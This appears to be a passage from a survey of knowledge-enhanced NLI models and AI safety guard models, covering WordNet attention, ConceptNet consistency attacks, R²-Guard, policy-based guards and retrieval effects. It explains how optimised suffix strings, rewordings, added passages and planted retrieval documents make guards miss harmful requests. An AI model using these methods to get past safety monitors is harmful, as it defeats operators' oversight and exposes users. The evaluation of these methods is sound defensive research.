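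Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, added word relations from WordNet to attention, the step that sets how much each word in a network draws on every other word. The network computes a similarity s for each pair of words and weights the pair in proportion to exp(s). Li and Sethy added a constant b to s whenever WordNet lists a relation between the two words. With b = 10, a listed relation multiplies the pair's weight by about 22,000 before the network scales the weights to sum to 1, so "violin" draws almost entirely on a related word such as "guitar".

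Attention has several parallel parts, called heads, and each of five relations had its own head. The network can therefore learn that a strong link in the head for opposites suggests a contradiction, while one in the head for synonyms does not. The table gives accuracy in percent. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and the small network has no such pretraining.

| Model | Ordinary sentences, without WordNet | Ordinary sentences, with WordNet | Changed words, without WordNet | Changed words, with WordNet |
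|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 86.0 | 86.3 | 50.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 94.1 |

BERT with WordNet matched the estimated human accuracy of 94.1%. But 7,164 of the 8,193 test pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%. The small network scored well below that, even with WordNet. A WordNet lookup with no network scored about 85.5%.

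Pretraining seems to have supplied most of the same knowledge. When Li and Sethy also trained BERT on a second dataset, WordNet raised its accuracy only from 93.2% to 93.9%. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) had found that outside knowledge helps most when training data is scarce. *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task* (2019) reported gains of 5 to 20 points over several text-only models on the changed-word test.

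The network also has to learn how to use the knowledge. When Li and Sethy added WordNet only after training, a larger version of their network improved from 48.2% to just 51.0%.

None of these figures measures performance against an adaptive attacker, because every model was tested on the same sentences. Such an attacker could look for word pairs that WordNet lacks, or reword the whole sentence.

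### A knowledge base that serves both sides

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, used ConceptNet for an attack as well as a defence. Their targets were models that explain their answers, and the attack tries to draw two contradictory explanations from the same model:

1. It takes an explanation the model has given, such as "a dirt bike is a motorbike".
2. It turns this into a contradictory statement by adding or removing "not", or by replacing a word with an opposite or unrelated one from ConceptNet.
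3. A separate network, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, writes an input likely to produce the contradictory statement.
4. The attack sends this input to the model and checks whether the model contradicts itself.

In one case, the model first generated the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. After the attack changed "a man is on a motorbike" to "the man is riding a motorbike", the model generated the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

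The attack found contradictions for 12.9% of the inference examples in 40 minutes when run against a model called WT5-base. An earlier attack based on handwritten templates took 10 days and found them for 2.2%. Such counts are harder to interpret because the attack doesn't limit how far an altered sentence can differ from the original. The researchers judged only 81.5% of the altered sentences they sampled to be natural, and they reduced the inference figures accordingly.

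The defence looks up the things mentioned in the input and appends the highest-ranked ConceptNet fact about each. In the dirt bike case, it added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, and the model then gave the same explanation both times. It also added a fact about the verb "desert", although the sentence was about a man riding in a desert.

Jang and colleagues report that models with this addition resisted 58% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. But about 20% of the remaining contradictions were new, occurring on examples where the original model had been consistent. If these two figures held for every model, the number of contradictions would fall by almost half. For WT5-base on the inference task, which had by far the highest rate of contradictions, the rate fell only from 12.9% to 11.5%. The researchers ran the attack from scratch on the defended models, but it didn't take into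 account which facts the defence would add.

### Linking categories of harm

A chat system often has a guard model, which screens the text going in or coming out and flags anything the operator forbids. Many guards score categories such as "violence" and "self-harm" separately. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) connects these scores with logical rules. Some rules link a category to the final verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and others link categories to each other, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Kang and Li also worked on COLEP, which uses rules in a similar way for images.

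R²-Guard combines the scores in a Markov logic network or, for speed, a probabilistic circuit. The calculation is the same as in the earlier cat and animal example, except that the rule raises a probability instead of lowering it.

In an invented example, a message scores 0.8 for "self-harm" but only 0.4 for "unsafe", and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has weight 2. The rule multiplies the weight of every combination of the two labels that satisfies it by e², or about 7.39.

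| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from scores | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | 7.39 | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 7.39 | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.12 | 7.39 | 0.89 |

The two "unsafe" rows have a combined weight of 2.95 out of 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.68, and a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. In Kang and Li's own example, the rules raise the probability from 0.48 to 0.63. The rule helps only if at least one relevant category still scores high after the attack. If an attacker rewrites the invented message so that "self-harm" scores only 0.2, the probability is 0.45 and the guard doesn't flag it.

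A rule of the form "category implies unsafe" can only raise the final probability of "unsafe". With ten such rules of weight 2, a harmless message that scores 0.3 for "unsafe" and 0.1 in each of ten categories gets a final probability of 0.51. The threshold and the rule weights must therefore depend on the number of rules.

The paper's best comparison is between R²-Guard and an ensemble that uses the same category models but no rules, and takes the highest score as its output. Kang and Li measured AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe texts that are flagged). The average AUPRC over six datasets was 0.869 for R²-Guard, 0.816 for the ensemble and 0.772 for LlamaGuard, a widely used guard from Meta. The rules thus improved the ranking of safe and unsafe texts that no attacker had optimised.

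### R²-Guard under attack

Kang and Li then tested the guards on disguised harmful requests. Some attacks append a string of characters found by optimisation, and others reword the request. The table gives the percentage of requests that each guard flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The R²-Guard results are for its Markov logic version.

| Attack | LlamaGuard | Ensemble | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
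| None | 82.4 | 88.3 | 100 |
| String computed on LlamaGuard | 36.2 | 68.8 | 100 |
| String computed on a copy of R²-Guard | 61.2 | 65.6 | 97.3 |
| Rewording, first method | 49.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Rewording, second method | 10.1 | 27.8 | 37.5 |

R²-Guard scored highest in every row, but the test set contains only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% throughout. Before any attack, R²-Guard flagged every request, while the ensemble missed 12%. R²-Guard's rules push scores upwards, so part of its lead may come from flagging text more readily, whether or not it is harmful. Lowering the ensemble's threshold until both guards flagged the same share of harmless texts would have made the comparison fair.

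The attack in the third row also did not target the category models and the rules jointly. Kang and Li trained a single language model to imitate R²-Guard's outputs and computed the string on that copy. KEMLP's evaluation used a similar copy, which probably contained little of the original's logic, and this may also be true of the R²-Guard copy.

Rewording reduced detection the most, and against the first rewording method the rules added only 2.4 points to the ensemble's result. Kang and Li point out that some rewritten requests are less harmful than the originals, as when "grab the gun" becomes "grab the water gun", so accepting them may be correct. Without a measure of how far a text departs from the original request, the detection rate can't distinguish a successful disguise from a request that has become harmless.

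### Policies in plain language

R²-Guard needs a model for each category and hand-written rules relating the categories. Several newer guards instead receive a written policy along with the conversation. The policy can include rules that can't be inferred from general knowledge of harmful text, such as a shop's ban on its chatbot giving discounts.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained such a guard on 40,000 artificial policies. On 543 test conversations with new rules, the guard's F1 score was 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, a general model, and 13.1% for a later version of LlamaGuard. As with WordNet, the model needed training to use the knowledge well. A small language model scored 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary safety data and 75.4% after training on policies.

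Reasoning didn't make up for the lack of such training. Liu et al. (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guard to reason before giving its verdict. In Hoover and colleagues' test, the guard scored 22.0% when it reasoned and 51.1% when it answered directly.

In some of the test conversations, users try to persuade the chatbot to break its rules, but Hoover and colleagues report no attacks designed to fool the guard itself.

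OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models that also reason from a supplied policy. They achieved F1 scores of 79% to 83% on two older moderation datasets. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them, so a written policy is most useful when an operator lacks such examples or the rules change often.

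Later guards extend the idea. *CourtGuard* (2026) retrieves clauses from a policy document and makes opposing language models base their arguments on them. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a guard to judge the actions of AI agents, using pairs in which the same action is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right on 71.8% of Hoover and colleagues' test set. These papers mainly address how well a guard adapts to new policies rather than whether it withstands an attacker. In *RSafe*, Zheng et al. do report better results on attacks unlike those in training, but an attack can be unfamiliar without being designed against the guard.

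An adaptive test would keep the policy unchanged, search for rewordings of a forbidden conversation that the guard accepts, and have people check whether each one still breaks the policy. Policy-based guards especially need such a test because they process the policy and the attacker's text in the same network, so the text may change how the guard applies the policy. In R²-Guard, by contrast, the attacker's text affects the category scores but not the rules.

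Other guards retrieve past attacks instead of policies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that these guards can store an attack only after encountering it and perform poorly on variants.

### Extra text that changes the verdict

Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the user's request to help the chat model answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how these passages affect guards. It compared the verdicts of five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each request. The passages did not make the requests less harmful.

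The guards' verdicts changed on 10.9% of the requests, with rates from 3% to 24% for individual guards, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards were applied to the chat models' answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers examined 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the effect, and even randomly chosen passages changed verdicts. The pattern reversed for harmless requests, where guards changed about 14% of their verdicts but only a third of the changes were for the worse. She et al. suggest that ordinary encyclopaedia text makes guards more likely to judge a request safe, which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some harmful requests.

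More reasoning barely helped. Setting the larger of two reasoning models to high effort lowered the share of verdicts that changed by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. The smaller model often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved text reduced changes in most cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes on harmful requests were for the worse.

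These results show that irrelevant text may sway a guard's decision, which makes any added knowledge a possible source of error, although they don't show that a relevant policy or fact would harm a guard.

### Tampering with the store of knowledge

An attacker who can add documents to the store could choose ones that mislead the guards, although nobody chose the Wikipedia passages to do this. She and colleagues cite several published attacks that poison a store to steer a model towards unsafe answers.

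The size of the store offers little protection, because the model receives only the few passages that best match the request. The collection in the experiments had almost 28 million passages, but if an attacker added five that matched a particular request better than all the others, the system would retrieve only the attacker's text for that request. Filtering the passages before the model receives them can reduce the risk.

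An attacker who plants a passage in the store can supply false evidence if the store holds facts, or add an exception that the operator never approved if it holds policies. A guard that learns from its own traffic may also store a harmful request as a harmless example if it accepted the request the first time.

Shared knowledge bases contain errors even without an attacker. ConceptNet listed "man" as an opposite of "person", and Jang and colleagues found eight such errors by inspecting 3,000 contradictions their attack had produced. An operator can check a few dozen rules of the kind R²-Guard uses but not millions of passages, though the operator can control who adds to the store. Publishing the rules reveals what the guard checks, but letting an attacker edit them also lets the attacker change those checks.

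A false piece of knowledge does less damage when a system uses many pieces at once, as was the case when Melacci and colleagues added false rules to their image system. A retrieval system that passes five passages to a language model has much less correct knowledge to outweigh a planted passage.
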